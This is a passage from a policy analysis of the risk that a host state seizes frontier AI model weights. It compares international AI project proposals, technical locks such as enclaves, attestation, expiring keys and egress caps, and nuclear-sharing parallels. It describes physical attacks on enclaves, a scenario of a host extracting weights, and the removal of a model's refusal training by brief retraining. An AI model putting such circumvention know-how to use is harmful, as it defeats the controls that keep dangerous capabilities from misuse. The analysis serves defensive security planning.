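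*Taking control* (2023) would give the switch to the international institution that develops the AI, rather than to each national leader. Fewer people could then misuse it, but its use would depend on who controls the institution, whose buildings would still have to be in some host state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for halting dangerous AI development, lets a technical body make quick decisions that the United States and China can later veto. A similar rule for a shared model might let one leader pause it for two days but require more leaders to agree to a longer pause. This would give the allies two days to respond to a real defection and limit the interruption from a false alarm to the same period.

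MacAskill also mentions a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own, but no one else's, if it thought other members were breaking the agreement. No founder could then blackmail all the others at once. But if the United States defected, its chips would keep running, and the allies would be destroying their own property to punish a partner that might do well enough without it.

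A kill switch is also weaker if it is on the defector's territory. If the United States defected, its engineers could disconnect the equipment that receives the signal, much as a host could have bypassed the American launch key at a Jupiter site. The designers could make the machines stop unless they regularly received permission from abroad, but then a broken cable might stop them. The switch also works only in the project's data centres, so once somebody has copied the decrypted weights to other American machines, shutting down the project would mostly hurt the allies.

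### Belfield's allied partnership

A plan from the University of Cambridge leaves much more power with the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets first access. The United States would make decisions after informing and consulting the other members, who would probably have no vote but could withdraw if they disliked the result.

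The computing clusters would be in the United States, and its national security agencies would protect them. Users elsewhere might reach the model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state. That body could adapt the model and offer it to local customers. These copies would be stationed in member states in much the same sense as US nuclear bombs are stationed in Belgium.

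Belfield compares this with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensed bodies, as inspectors monitor nuclear plants, to stop them copying the model or training it to do dangerous things. The comparison understates the difficulty. A power station uses up its fuel, and inspectors can weigh what is left, but they could not tell from a model file whether anyone had copied it.

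In the wider system that Belfield proposes, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips, and a state that broke the rules would lose access to them as a penalty. This would hurt a government that wanted to keep up with later models, but it would not stop that government from running a seized copy on chips it already had.

Belfield also describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which he likens to "distributing a veto". That could prevent a secret training run but would not limit what a host could do with a finished model it already held.

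If the United States defected, the allies could respond by leaving. Together they have the chip supply chain and much of the necessary talent, so Belfield thinks they might have a credible alternative to an American project. He also sees a weakness, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. If the United States broke away after the model was finished, the allies would leave too late to deny it the model.

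### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford research initiative and others, proposes that mid-sized countries build advanced models together, without either of the leading states. It estimates that the European Union has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Sophia Hatz, a co-author, later proposed a similar pooling of resources after Europe lost access to Mythos.

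They worry most about an outside supplier cutting off its customers, so they would use as little computing power as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership. This would have protected members from an order like the one in June 2026, but not from an American refusal to sell them more chips, which the plan still needs.

The members would also have to trust one another. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, because researchers work better in large groups and chips perform better when concentrated in one place. Members without a facility would depend on those with one. If a new government in a host state took over its facility, the others might lose the model they had paid for. The blueprint contains no split key, kill switch or other specific remedy for this.

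The blueprint lets the founders decide how to distribute the finished model and assumes, for illustration, that they would license it. If they published the weights instead, a host could still seize the chips but would have no reason to seize the model, and no member could cut off another's access to it. However, outsiders would also get the model for free, including any government or criminal group that the members wanted to keep it from.

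| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Partnership of mid-sized states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States on most matters, with allied consent on major ones | The United States, after consulting allies | The founders, under rules not yet written |
| Where the main sites are | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | The United States | A few member states |
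| Remedy if the main host defects | Split key and kill switches | Allies leave and withhold what they supply | None specified |
| Remedy if a smaller host defects | The same, plus exclusion from AI trade | Monitoring and loss of future chips | None specified |

MacAskill's plan has the strongest protection of the three, but a smaller host could still do serious damage. If a German government seized a project data centre while the model was running, the six-of-nine rule would not hinder the government. The other founders would have to use the kill switch before German technicians found a way to copy the weights off the machines.

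## Technical locks for model weights in a host's hands

The six-of-nine key in MacAskill's plan protects a model only while nobody is running it. Ordinary chips can't run encrypted weights, so the weights stay decrypted inside the data centre for as long as the service runs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 AI and security experts, argues that only protection built into the hardware can secure the weights during that time.

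A stored backup is much easier to protect than a copy that people in the host country are using. An owner could leave an encrypted backup in almost any country if it kept the key at home, because no existing computer could find the key by guessing.

Engineers can protect a running copy in several ways. None is enough alone against a government that controls the building, and some interfere with each other.

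### Keys for particular chips

An owner can restrict which machines can decrypt the model. A suitable chip contains a secret number that should never leave it. It also has a matching public number, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this chip can read. The owner encrypts the model file once, with an ordinary key, and then encrypts that key separately for each chip in the data centre. Someone who copies the disks gets the encrypted file and a set of encrypted keys, which are useless without the chips.

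*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes encrypting the weights file on small devices with a key that depends on a secret only a protected area of the processor can read. The encryption also reveals any change to the file. Without that protection, an attacker might learn the weights by altering the file a little at a time and watching how the model's answers changed. The encryption does not stop anyone from deleting the file.

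This protection is cheap and uses standard cryptography. The main inconvenience is having to authorise a new chip whenever an old one fails. It works well against a thief who steals a disk, but a host that seizes the whole data centre also gets the authorised chips.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model more closely to its hardware. One uses the tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights work properly only on the matching chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the transistors. That would leave no file to copy, but the owner could not update the model, and a host could use the chips until they wore out. It would also be expensive, because developers replace their best models every few months and each new model would need new chips.

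### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its data and code secret even from the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts what it puts in memory, and software outside the protected area, including the operating system, cannot read what is inside. This approach is called confidential computing, and Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to offer it.

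According to Gekker and colleagues, confidential computing could let a company run a secret model on hardware it does not own, as a copy stationed abroad requires. Irregular, a security company that wrote a paper with Anthropic on running models this way, distinguishes three parties that each want to keep something from the others: the owner of the model, the user with private data, and the cloud company with the machines.

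The protection is useful against a hacker who has taken over the operating system, or a curious cloud employee. It slows the model down, and how much depends on the hardware and the workload. Gekker and colleagues want better measurements of the slowdown. Faults are also harder to investigate because engineers cannot look inside the protected area. As of 2026, the big cloud companies sell the technology and are working with OpenAI and Anthropic to use it for their models, but a large gap remains between demonstrations and everyday service.

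Trusted execution environments are much less useful against someone with physical access to the machine. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that used such access to defeat commercial versions. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports that the latest attack defeated the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and that it was cheap and fairly simple. The attacker also has to control the operating system, but a host government in possession of the data centre would have both that control and physical access.

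AMD's security notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers exposed encrypted data while the machine was running. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of the product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Schneier objects that these environments are supposed to withstand physical access.

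The manufacturers say their products do not protect against an attack by the host. This exclusion is commercially reasonable, because most of their customers rent machines from a large cloud company that guards its buildings, and worry about hackers and other tenants. But an owner who keeps a copy of a model abroad cannot rely on these products if the host is the attacker.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor to isolate their memory, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states. The draft calls for AI chips that can block access from the rest of the machine without relying on it. It also notes that an attacker might extract the weights by combining several permitted operations, and that current chips have nothing to prevent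 this.

### Remote attestation

Before sending a model's key abroad, the owner needs to know what hardware and software will receive it. With remote attestation, the owner sends the distant chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is running, signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key, and sends them back. The owner checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software, and only then releases the model's key. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old reply.

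Checking a chip's attestation report before releasing the weights stops an owner from handing them to a counterfeit chip or to altered software. The check takes very little time. But the report covers only the chip and its software, so it would look the same if soldiers took over the building and left the machines alone.

Attestation could also help show where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that would prove their location by how quickly they answered servers around the world. This would expose a host that moved the chips to another country. Location reports, like other attestation reports, fail if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because a computer anywhere could then sign false reports.

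The owner also has to trust the manufacturer, which certifies the chips and, in current systems, manages the keys by default. This may not matter much when one American company uses another's chips. But if nine states owned a model together, American manufacturers would be certifying the machines meant to restrain the United States.

Chip companies already sell attestation, but each uses its own format. Gekker and colleagues list what is still missing, including a common standard and tools that outsiders could use to check attestation reports.

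### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that erase the keys when sensors detect someone trying to get in. An AI chip in a similar enclosure would be much harder to attack physically. If the sensors detected tampering, the enclosure could erase only the keys, so that the owner could authorise the chip again later, or it could destroy the chip. Destroying the chip is safer against a host, but much more expensive after a false alarm, such as a technician's mistake during a repair.

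Such an enclosure is hard to build for AI chips because they are far more complicated than the processor in a bank's module and produce a lot of heat that has to escape. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a single sealed device that would hold the weights and do all the computing. It would have no operating system and would accept almost nothing except questions for the model. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent.

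The module does not exist yet. Gekker and colleagues quote estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance that could hold off a powerful state, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in under two years. The two estimates are for different devices, and both count from when the work is funded. Several people who wrote the 2026 agenda work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies. Their list of priorities should be read with care for that reason, but the connection hardly weakens their admission that the hardware is not ready.

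Even a perfect enclosure would leave one obvious problem. A host that could not open the module could still send it questions.

### Keys that expire

A permissive action link normally stays open once someone has entered the code. A model's owner can make the lock close again automatically by letting the chip use the key only for a limited period, called a lease. Before the lease runs out, the owner's server abroad checks the machine's attestation report and sends a signed renewal. If no renewal comes, the chip deletes the key and clears the weights from its memory.

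Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and the owner renews it every hour. If the connection breaks, the machine can run for another 23 to 24 hours. That is long enough to outlast most cable faults, but it also gives a hostile host most of a day to use the model. A one-hour lease would limit the host to an hour at most, but any longer fault would stop the service. The owner could even require a signature from abroad for every question, so that the model stopped answering as soon as the link failed.

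The host controls the power and everything else around the chip, so the chip needs a clock that the host cannot stop or turn back. The chip could instead count its own operations and stop after a fixed number, but it must keep that count through restarts, or the host could reuse the same lease.

Cloud companies already issue short-lived keys in software, and an owner could do the same inside a trusted execution environment today. The lease would then be only as secure as that environment. Leases also have a political drawback, because they leave an ally about as dependent on Washington as Europe was in June 2026.

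### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so an owner can use a physical device to cap how fast data leaves the data centre. The answers would still get out, but the weights would take too long to copy out.

For example, a site that produces 25,000 tokens a second across all its users would need to send out about 100 kilobytes a second, at roughly four bytes per token. At that rate, the 800-gigabyte model would take about 93 days to leave, even if the thief used the whole connection. A less precise copy, with half a byte per weight instead of the original two, would still take 23 days, which should be long enough for somebody to notice.

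Thiergart and colleagues make a cap of this kind central to their draft standard because it works even when every other defence has failed and nobody has detected the thief. However, sites that make video need much larger connections, and training one model across several sites may become impractical because the draft allows larger transfers only on encrypted disks carried by hand.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special buildings for running models, fitted with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. It says engineers could build the buildings now with proven technology. Because they would have fixed software, limited connections and tight restrictions on entry, RAND recommends them for purposes such as national security and emergency response rather than for general use. The next step for the design would be a prototype.

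The cap is probably the best of these measures against a spy inside the network, because it relies on arithmetic and a simple device. It fails quickly against a host, whose soldiers can unplug the device and connect another cable, or carry the machines out. The security of the weights then depends on whether they ever appear unencrypted outside the chips.

### Splitting a model between sites

The owner could also split the model between countries. A large model is a series of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before, so a site in one country could hold the first half of the layers and a site in another the second half. A host that seized its site would have only half the model, which produces nothing useful by itself.

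Running the model across two sites slows its answers. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before it. If the sites are 5,000 kilometres apart, every token needs a round trip of at least 50 milliseconds, so a thousand-token answer takes at least 50 seconds longer. The chips can serve other users while they wait, but each user still notices the delay.

Splitting a model can also conflict with a limit on outgoing data. Suppose the layers pass on 16,384 numbers per token at two bytes each, which is about 33 kilobytes. A host with the first half would need an outgoing connection of about 820 megabytes a second to handle the same 25,000 tokens a second. That connection could send out the host's 400 gigabytes of weights in about eight minutes. The owner could reduce this risk by giving the host the second half, which sends out only finished tokens. But Thiergart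 and colleagues forbid any direct network connection between the protected areas of different sites, so under their draft an owner could not split a running model between sites at all.

A determined host might also try to train a replacement for the missing half, starting from the half it has. How much effort this would save is uncertain and presumably depends on how much of the model is missing.

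Operators routinely split large models among chips in the same building. Since 2022, volunteers in a research project called Petals have split published models among computers over the internet, generating a few tokens a second. No company is publicly known to have served a leading closed model split across a border.

### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for describing how well an organisation protects its models. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that the defences should withstand.

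| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
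| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 5, the highest security level, assumes an attacker with skills years ahead of anything public and access that its state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues expect this attacker to recruit employees, corrupt suppliers, break into buildings and pick up stray signals from equipment. Their draft therefore requires shielded rooms, two people for any unescorted work near the weights, and no network connection to the outside world. The task force behind the draft includes engineers from leading AI companies and hopes to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that no company has reached it yet.

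The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, similarly finds that some developers promise to protect their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly level 3, while others make no public promise. Securing buildings and hardware suppliers would probably take years. Work at NIST, the American standards agency, was also at an early stage in July 2026, when it published the first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for comment.

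The safety report found no confirmed public case of weight theft by December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly, but a leak by someone with permission to use the model is different from theft. Neither finding is much evidence about whether hosts copy models, because a government that did so by secret order would not announce it.

A bigger difficulty is that RAND designed these levels with an outside attacker in mind. RAND includes "military takeover" in its list of 38 ways to get at the weights, but most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government trying to copy them secretly. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Level 5 also relies on the company to vet its staff, control physical access and inspect its chips, and a company can do none of this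 once the host has expelled it.

A host can get into a building on its own territory without spending a billion dollars. It may lack the skill to do much once inside, since few governments have agencies of the kind that level 5 describes. But the attacks of 2025 were cheap, so skill is not much of a barrier with today's chips, and a host could ask a more capable friendly government for help. A data centre at level 5 might therefore resist a great power's spies for years but lose its model to a small host within weeks. Tamper-resistant hardware would reduce this risk more than any improvement to the guards or the network.

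### Refusals and loyalty rules

If the hardware locks fail, the model itself might still refuse to help whoever took it. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they could train one to refuse anyone without a password. Scher and Thiergart suggest models that refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps very hard for more capable ones.

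Such rules are weak protection for stolen weights because they are part of the weights. Gekker and colleagues cite research that removed a model's safeguards with fairly few training examples and left its abilities intact. The developer's external filters, which check questions and answers, help even less because the new holder can run the model without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, therefore treats security against theft as separate from teaching a model to refuse.

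A model without the dangerous ability would be better than one that refuses to use it, because refusal leaves the ability in place and more training can bring it out again. However, Shah and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to remove such an ability from a trained model, and that doing so might also damage useful abilities.

The holder of a copy can also attempt retraining as often as it likes, starting again from the original file whenever an attempt ruins the model.

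An owner could keep the loyalty rule secret so that the host would not know what to train away. At best, this might make a cautious government reluctant to use a stolen model for its most sensitive work. But the owner could never be sure that the rule had survived retraining, and honest customers would have good reason to refuse a model that might contain hidden instructions.

### A data centre whose staff are expelled

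This case and its times are invented. An American company runs a model in a host state, with the weights decrypted only inside trusted execution environments. Each lease on the decryption key lasts 24 hours, and the company renews it every hour, on the hour. At 9:10 one morning, soldiers arrive and order the staff out. Headquarters needs half an hour to find out what happened and decide to erase the model.

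| Time | If the link stays up | If the host cuts the link at 9:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The company renews the leases | The company renews the leases |
| 9:10 | Soldiers enter, and staff call headquarters | Soldiers enter, and headquarters sees only a lost connection |
| 9:40 | Headquarters orders the machines to delete their keys and clear their memory | Headquarters sends the same order, but it does not arrive |
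| 9:41 | The host has chips and an encrypted file | The host can still question the model |
| 9:00 next day | No change | The leases lapse, and the machines delete their keys |

While the link is up, the company can do nearly everything it needs to remotely. It can have the machines delete the key, which makes the stored file unreadable. This is faster than overwriting the disks, which would take more than 13 minutes at a gigabyte a second. The company can also cancel the staff's passwords and remove the chips from its list of approved machines, so that the chips never receive another key.

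If the host cuts the link to headquarters first, none of these orders will get through. Cancelling the passwords at headquarters may not help either, because local servers that have not received the change could go on accepting them. The local staff should therefore have no password that opens the weights. If the company had installed an erase button and authorized its local staff to use it, someone inside could still press it before soldiers reached the machines.

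Otherwise the leases are the only protection left, and the host has until 9:00 the next day to extract the weights. Technicians starting from nothing might need two days and fail, but those who have practised on the same type of machine might need six hours and finish that afternoon, before the deletion next morning. A one-hour lease would have expired before they finished, but the company cannot know in advance how fast they are. The host must also keep the machines running. If it cut the power along with the link, the decrypted weights would soon fade from the chips' memory, and the machines would need a new key from abroad to start again.

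The most secure data centres are cut off from outside networks, which makes remote erasure harder. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that such a data centre cannot have a remote shutdown device. In her plan for an American government project, the president's order to stop would go to a designated person in the project. That works at home, but in a host state the soldiers seizing the site would have removed that person. A one-way link into the building could carry renewals and an order to erase without letting the weights out. But the owner would get no attestation reports back, and so would not know whether the weights had been erased.

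Even if the leases work perfectly, the host in the second column can use the model for a day. At 25,000 tokens a second, it could collect about 2.2 billion tokens of answers. Gekker and colleagues warn that someone can train an imitation on a model's answers even if the weights never leave the secure hardware. The timetable also assumes that the host starts work on the morning of the expulsion. A host that planned ahead would try to copy the weights while the staff were still there and the attestation reports still looked normal, then send in soldiers.

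## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, rivalry between great powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is about stationing weapons with allies. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

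### What carries over

The United States owned the nuclear bombs on allied airfields, and signed agreements confirmed this, but the 1962 survey found that the host's troops could take the weapons on alert. An AI company with weights in a foreign data centre also legally owns something that other people can physically reach. Its position is weaker in one respect, because it has only a contract and private guards who must obey local law, whereas the Pentagon had a few armed soldiers at each site.

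A host's government can also change faster than its agreements. The officers who tried to take over Turkey in July 2016 included the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, and their attempt began and failed within a day. A large data centre takes years to build and its chips stay useful for several more, so the locks on a model held there may have to work against a different government from the one the owner studied before signing.

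Removal poses the same political difficulty in both cases. Taking the bombs out of Turkey after the coup attempt would have looked like a judgment against Turkey, and closing a data centre during a dispute with its host country would look similar. The closure would also cut off the ministries, banks and hospitals that had come to depend on the site. Physically, removing a model is much easier than removing bombs. It takes a working connection and machines that still execute a delete command, rather than cargo planes and an open runway.

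The nuclear comparison is weaker for locks, because more parties have to trust them. A permissive action link had to satisfy the United States, which designed it, held the code and could keep its workings secret from the hosts. If several states own a model together, each has to trust that the lock restrains the others, which is difficult without inspecting it. In a study that Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing over nuclear safety. He found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. He expects proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI" to run into the same problem. Allies with enough trust to share the technology would also have less need of the lock.

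### A file that nobody can recall or count

A host that seizes a model's weights can copy them as often as it likes, whereas seizing ten bombs gives it only ten. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, notes that a competitor with a stolen model can reuse it, retrain it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.

Adding hosts makes it less likely that a country will lose all its bombs, but more likely that it will lose a model copied in full to each host. Suppose the United States moves 90 bombs from one host to nine equally reliable ones, with ten bombs each. On average it would lose as many bombs as before, but it would be very unlikely to lose all 90. If each of the nine hosts held a full copy of a model instead, a seizure by any one of them would be enough to lose the whole model.

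The owner also cannot get a copied model back. The serial-number checks on Ukraine's tactical warheads could show that all of them had gone back to Russia, but a host could return every server with the original file intact and still have a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a website can take down published weights, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the file can upload it somewhere else.

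A government that secretly copied a model would probably guard it at first. But each government with a stolen copy adds another place from which the model could leak to the public. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because publication would also give it to terrorists.

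Counting is one of the main tools of nuclear security, but it cannot show whether anyone has copied a file. A log might record an unusual transfer, but a host that controls the building may be able to alter the log. The nearest substitute is to count chips. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage points out that a chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors could ask a country to account for most of its computing power and worry about the rest. That might expose a host that was secretly training a rival model, but probably not one that ran a stolen copy for its own analysts, since the hypothetical 800-gigabyte model needs only a little more than ten chips.

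Invisible theft is also hard to deter. Seizing a bomb would be an open attack on an ally, and the host would expect retaliation. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important item on their list. But a threat of retaliation loses its force if the attacker can stay hidden, a problem Karl Mueller discusses in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An owner who suspected a host of copying its model would have to accuse an ally without much evidence.

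An owner, however, loses much less by erasing a model in place than by destroying a bomb. The company still has the same file at home and can restore the service the next day if the alarm was false, so it can act on weak evidence. But erasure helps only if no copy has left the site, and the owner can never be sure of that. It therefore works well against a coup by people who had no earlier access to the site, but poorly against a government that has been preparing for months.

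### How quickly a stolen model ages

A nuclear bomb keeps its value for decades. The older B61s that the United States recently replaced in Europe dated from the Cold War and could still have destroyed a city. A stolen model soon competes with newer ones, including some that anyone can download for free. The lag between the best closed models and the best freely available ones therefore roughly measures how long a stolen model gives the thief an advantage.

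Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that published models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. The estimated lag therefore depends a good deal on the measure used.

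The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

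If the true lag is between four and eight months, a host that seized a model three months after its release would have an advantage over the free alternative for one to five months.

A lock that only delays a seizer is more useful for a model than for a bomb, because models go out of date. If a permissive action link fails after six months, the seizer has the same bomb as on the first day, whereas a host that took six months to break into a sealed enclosure might get a model no better than one it could by then download. The enclosure would therefore not have to hold forever, though nobody yet sells one for AI chips that would keep a government out for six months.

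Ageing offers only limited protection, because an old model can still do everything it could do when it was new. AISI, the British institute, says that publishing a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse, and a stolen copy creates a similar risk on a smaller scale. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. A theft soon after release takes away most of that time.

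Average scores can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In the British and American test of July 2026, the published model Kimi K3 got through the whole of a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That difference would matter to an intelligence service. A capable host could also train a stolen model further, so that it fell behind more slowly. And the lag is short only because a few companies, mostly Chinese, keep publishing their best models. If they stopped, a stolen model could stay ahead of the published ones for years.

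Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as on how capable its AI systems are. A host that seized a model but had only a dozen chips could not automate much of an economy or an army. The owner therefore keeps some influence after a seizure if it can stop selling chips to the host, though less if the host has also seized a whole data centre.

### Nine hosts over ten years: an illustration

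The risk of a seizure grows with the number of hosts. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 1 per cent chance of seizing its copy in any year, regardless of what happens elsewhere. The chance that *n* hosts all go ten years without a seizure is then 0.99^(10*n*), so the chance of at least one seizure in that time is 1 − 0.99^(10*n*).

Suppose also that the locks fail in one seizure out of five, so that the host can use the weights. Each host's yearly chance of getting usable weights is then 0.2 per cent, and 0.998 replaces 0.99 in the formula.

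| Number of hosts | Chance of at least one seizure in ten years | Chance that at least one host gets usable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 60% | 16.5% |

With nine hosts, a seizure is more likely than not, and there is about a one-in-six chance of a usable loss.

Nobody knows the yearly rate of seizure, but the history of nuclear sharing provides a rough check. The five present hosts have each had American weapons for more than sixty years, which makes over 300 host-years without a known seizure. If the rate had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of no seizures in 300 host-years would have been 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. One per cent is therefore probably too high for bombs in NATO countries, but it may be too low for model weights, which a host could take by secret order and use in offices and ministries the same week.

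The average also hides large differences between hosts. If eight hosts each have a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and the ninth has a risk of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one seizure in ten years is 45 per cent. With the ninth host alone, it would be 40 per cent. Leaving out one unstable country can therefore reduce the risk more than leaving out several stable ones.

The weights could also leak from their owner's country. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that a company could protect them from the most capable states without crippling its own research. If the chance of such a leak is 20 per cent over ten years, adding the nine hosts raises the total risk to 33 per cent. The hosts add less to the total if a leak from the owner's country is more likely.

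The least realistic assumption is that crises in the host states are independent. The Cyprus crisis affected two NATO hosts at once, and the collapse of the Soviet Union left weapons in three new states besides Russia. An owner can also give all its hosts the same reason to act. If nine allies had been hosting copies of Mythos in June 2026, the American order to cut off foreigners would have affected all of them on the same evening.

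Suppose seizures happen only during a general crisis, which has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, and each host then has a 50 per cent chance of seizing its copy. Each host's yearly risk is still 1 per cent. But the ten-year chance of at least one seizure among nine hosts falls from 60 to 18 per cent, because the seizures tend to happen in the same years. The chance of a usable loss falls from 16.5 to about 12 per cent if the locks still fail independently. In a crisis, the owner faces four or five hostile hosts at once, on average.

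Shared crises have the opposite effect on a six-of-nine key like MacAskill's. Splitting the key makes it more secure because a thief has to seize six shares, but a single crisis can allow all six to be seized at once. Suppose that people who seize founders' shares keep them and cooperate with each other. If the risks are independent, the chance that they collect six shares within ten years is about 1 in 20,000. If seizures happen only in general crises, it is about 1 in 18.

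### One holder or many

An owner could avoid all of these risks by keeping the model at home, but other states would then have to accept a single holder. In his Forethought plan, MacAskill argues that an international project would constrain each country and so reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, but he adds that more participants could make the weights harder to secure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state that alone possessed superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

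Some of the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues are more sceptical. James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons, because that country could still destroy some of the invader's cities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect any lead one major power has over another to be too short and too uncertain to let it reorder the world. But Fearon's argument does not help most allies much, because only two of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons. A sole holder can also do harm without invading anyone, by cutting off countries that depend on its model.

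Does spreading copies remove this power to act alone, or does it pass the power to the hosts?

The best argument that spreading copies across several countries removes the power of holding one is that some acts work only while nobody else has the model. A sole holder can ration access, charge what it likes, or build a lead in weapons and espionage that others cannot answer. If nine states can each run the model, one state's refusal to share is only an inconvenience, and a state that turns its copy against the others faces eight opponents with the same tools. Even a coup in one host does limited damage, because the new rulers gain nothing that the other hosts lack. MacAskill also thinks leaders of democracies seldom want to become autocrats, so a coalition's median leader is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. Each member would insist on checks too, because it feared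 the others.

The strongest argument that distributing copies passes the power to the hosts concerns acts that one holder can carry out alone. Any of the nine governments could publish the weights, strip out the safeguards or use the model in an attack, and the other eight could not undo it. In practice, the most reckless or most mistaken government would decide for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each government independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish the weights, the chance that at least one of the nine will publish them is 37 per cent. Having the same model would not protect the other eight from something like a new disease, which is much easier to release than to stop.

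Both arguments are right about the acts they describe, since having more holders makes domination and cut-offs less likely but leaks and reckless uses more likely. Which dangers matter more depends on what the model can do. If it mainly writes software and answers questions, losing access is probably the greater danger. If it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a single leak could be worse than years of dependence on the United States.

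Spreading copies is worthwhile if *rH* > *qh*, where *r* is the amount by which it reduces the chance of serious abuse by a sole holder, *H* is the harm from that abuse, *q* is the added chance of a leak, and *h* is the harm from a leak. With *q* at 16.5 per cent, as in the example with nine independent hosts, spreading has to reduce the chance of abuse by more than 1.65 percentage points if a leak would do a tenth as much harm as the abuse, and by more than 16.5 points if it would do as much harm.

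Even this calculation makes spreading copies look better than it is, because the 16.5 per cent assumes locked copies, which do little to restrain the owner. If the owner removes the locks, *r* goes up, but a host can then misuse or leak the weights without first seizing anything.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What a host could take | Who can use the model without anyone's consent | What happens if one site is lost |
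|---|---|---|---|
| One site | The whole model, if the site is abroad | Whoever controls the site | The service stops |
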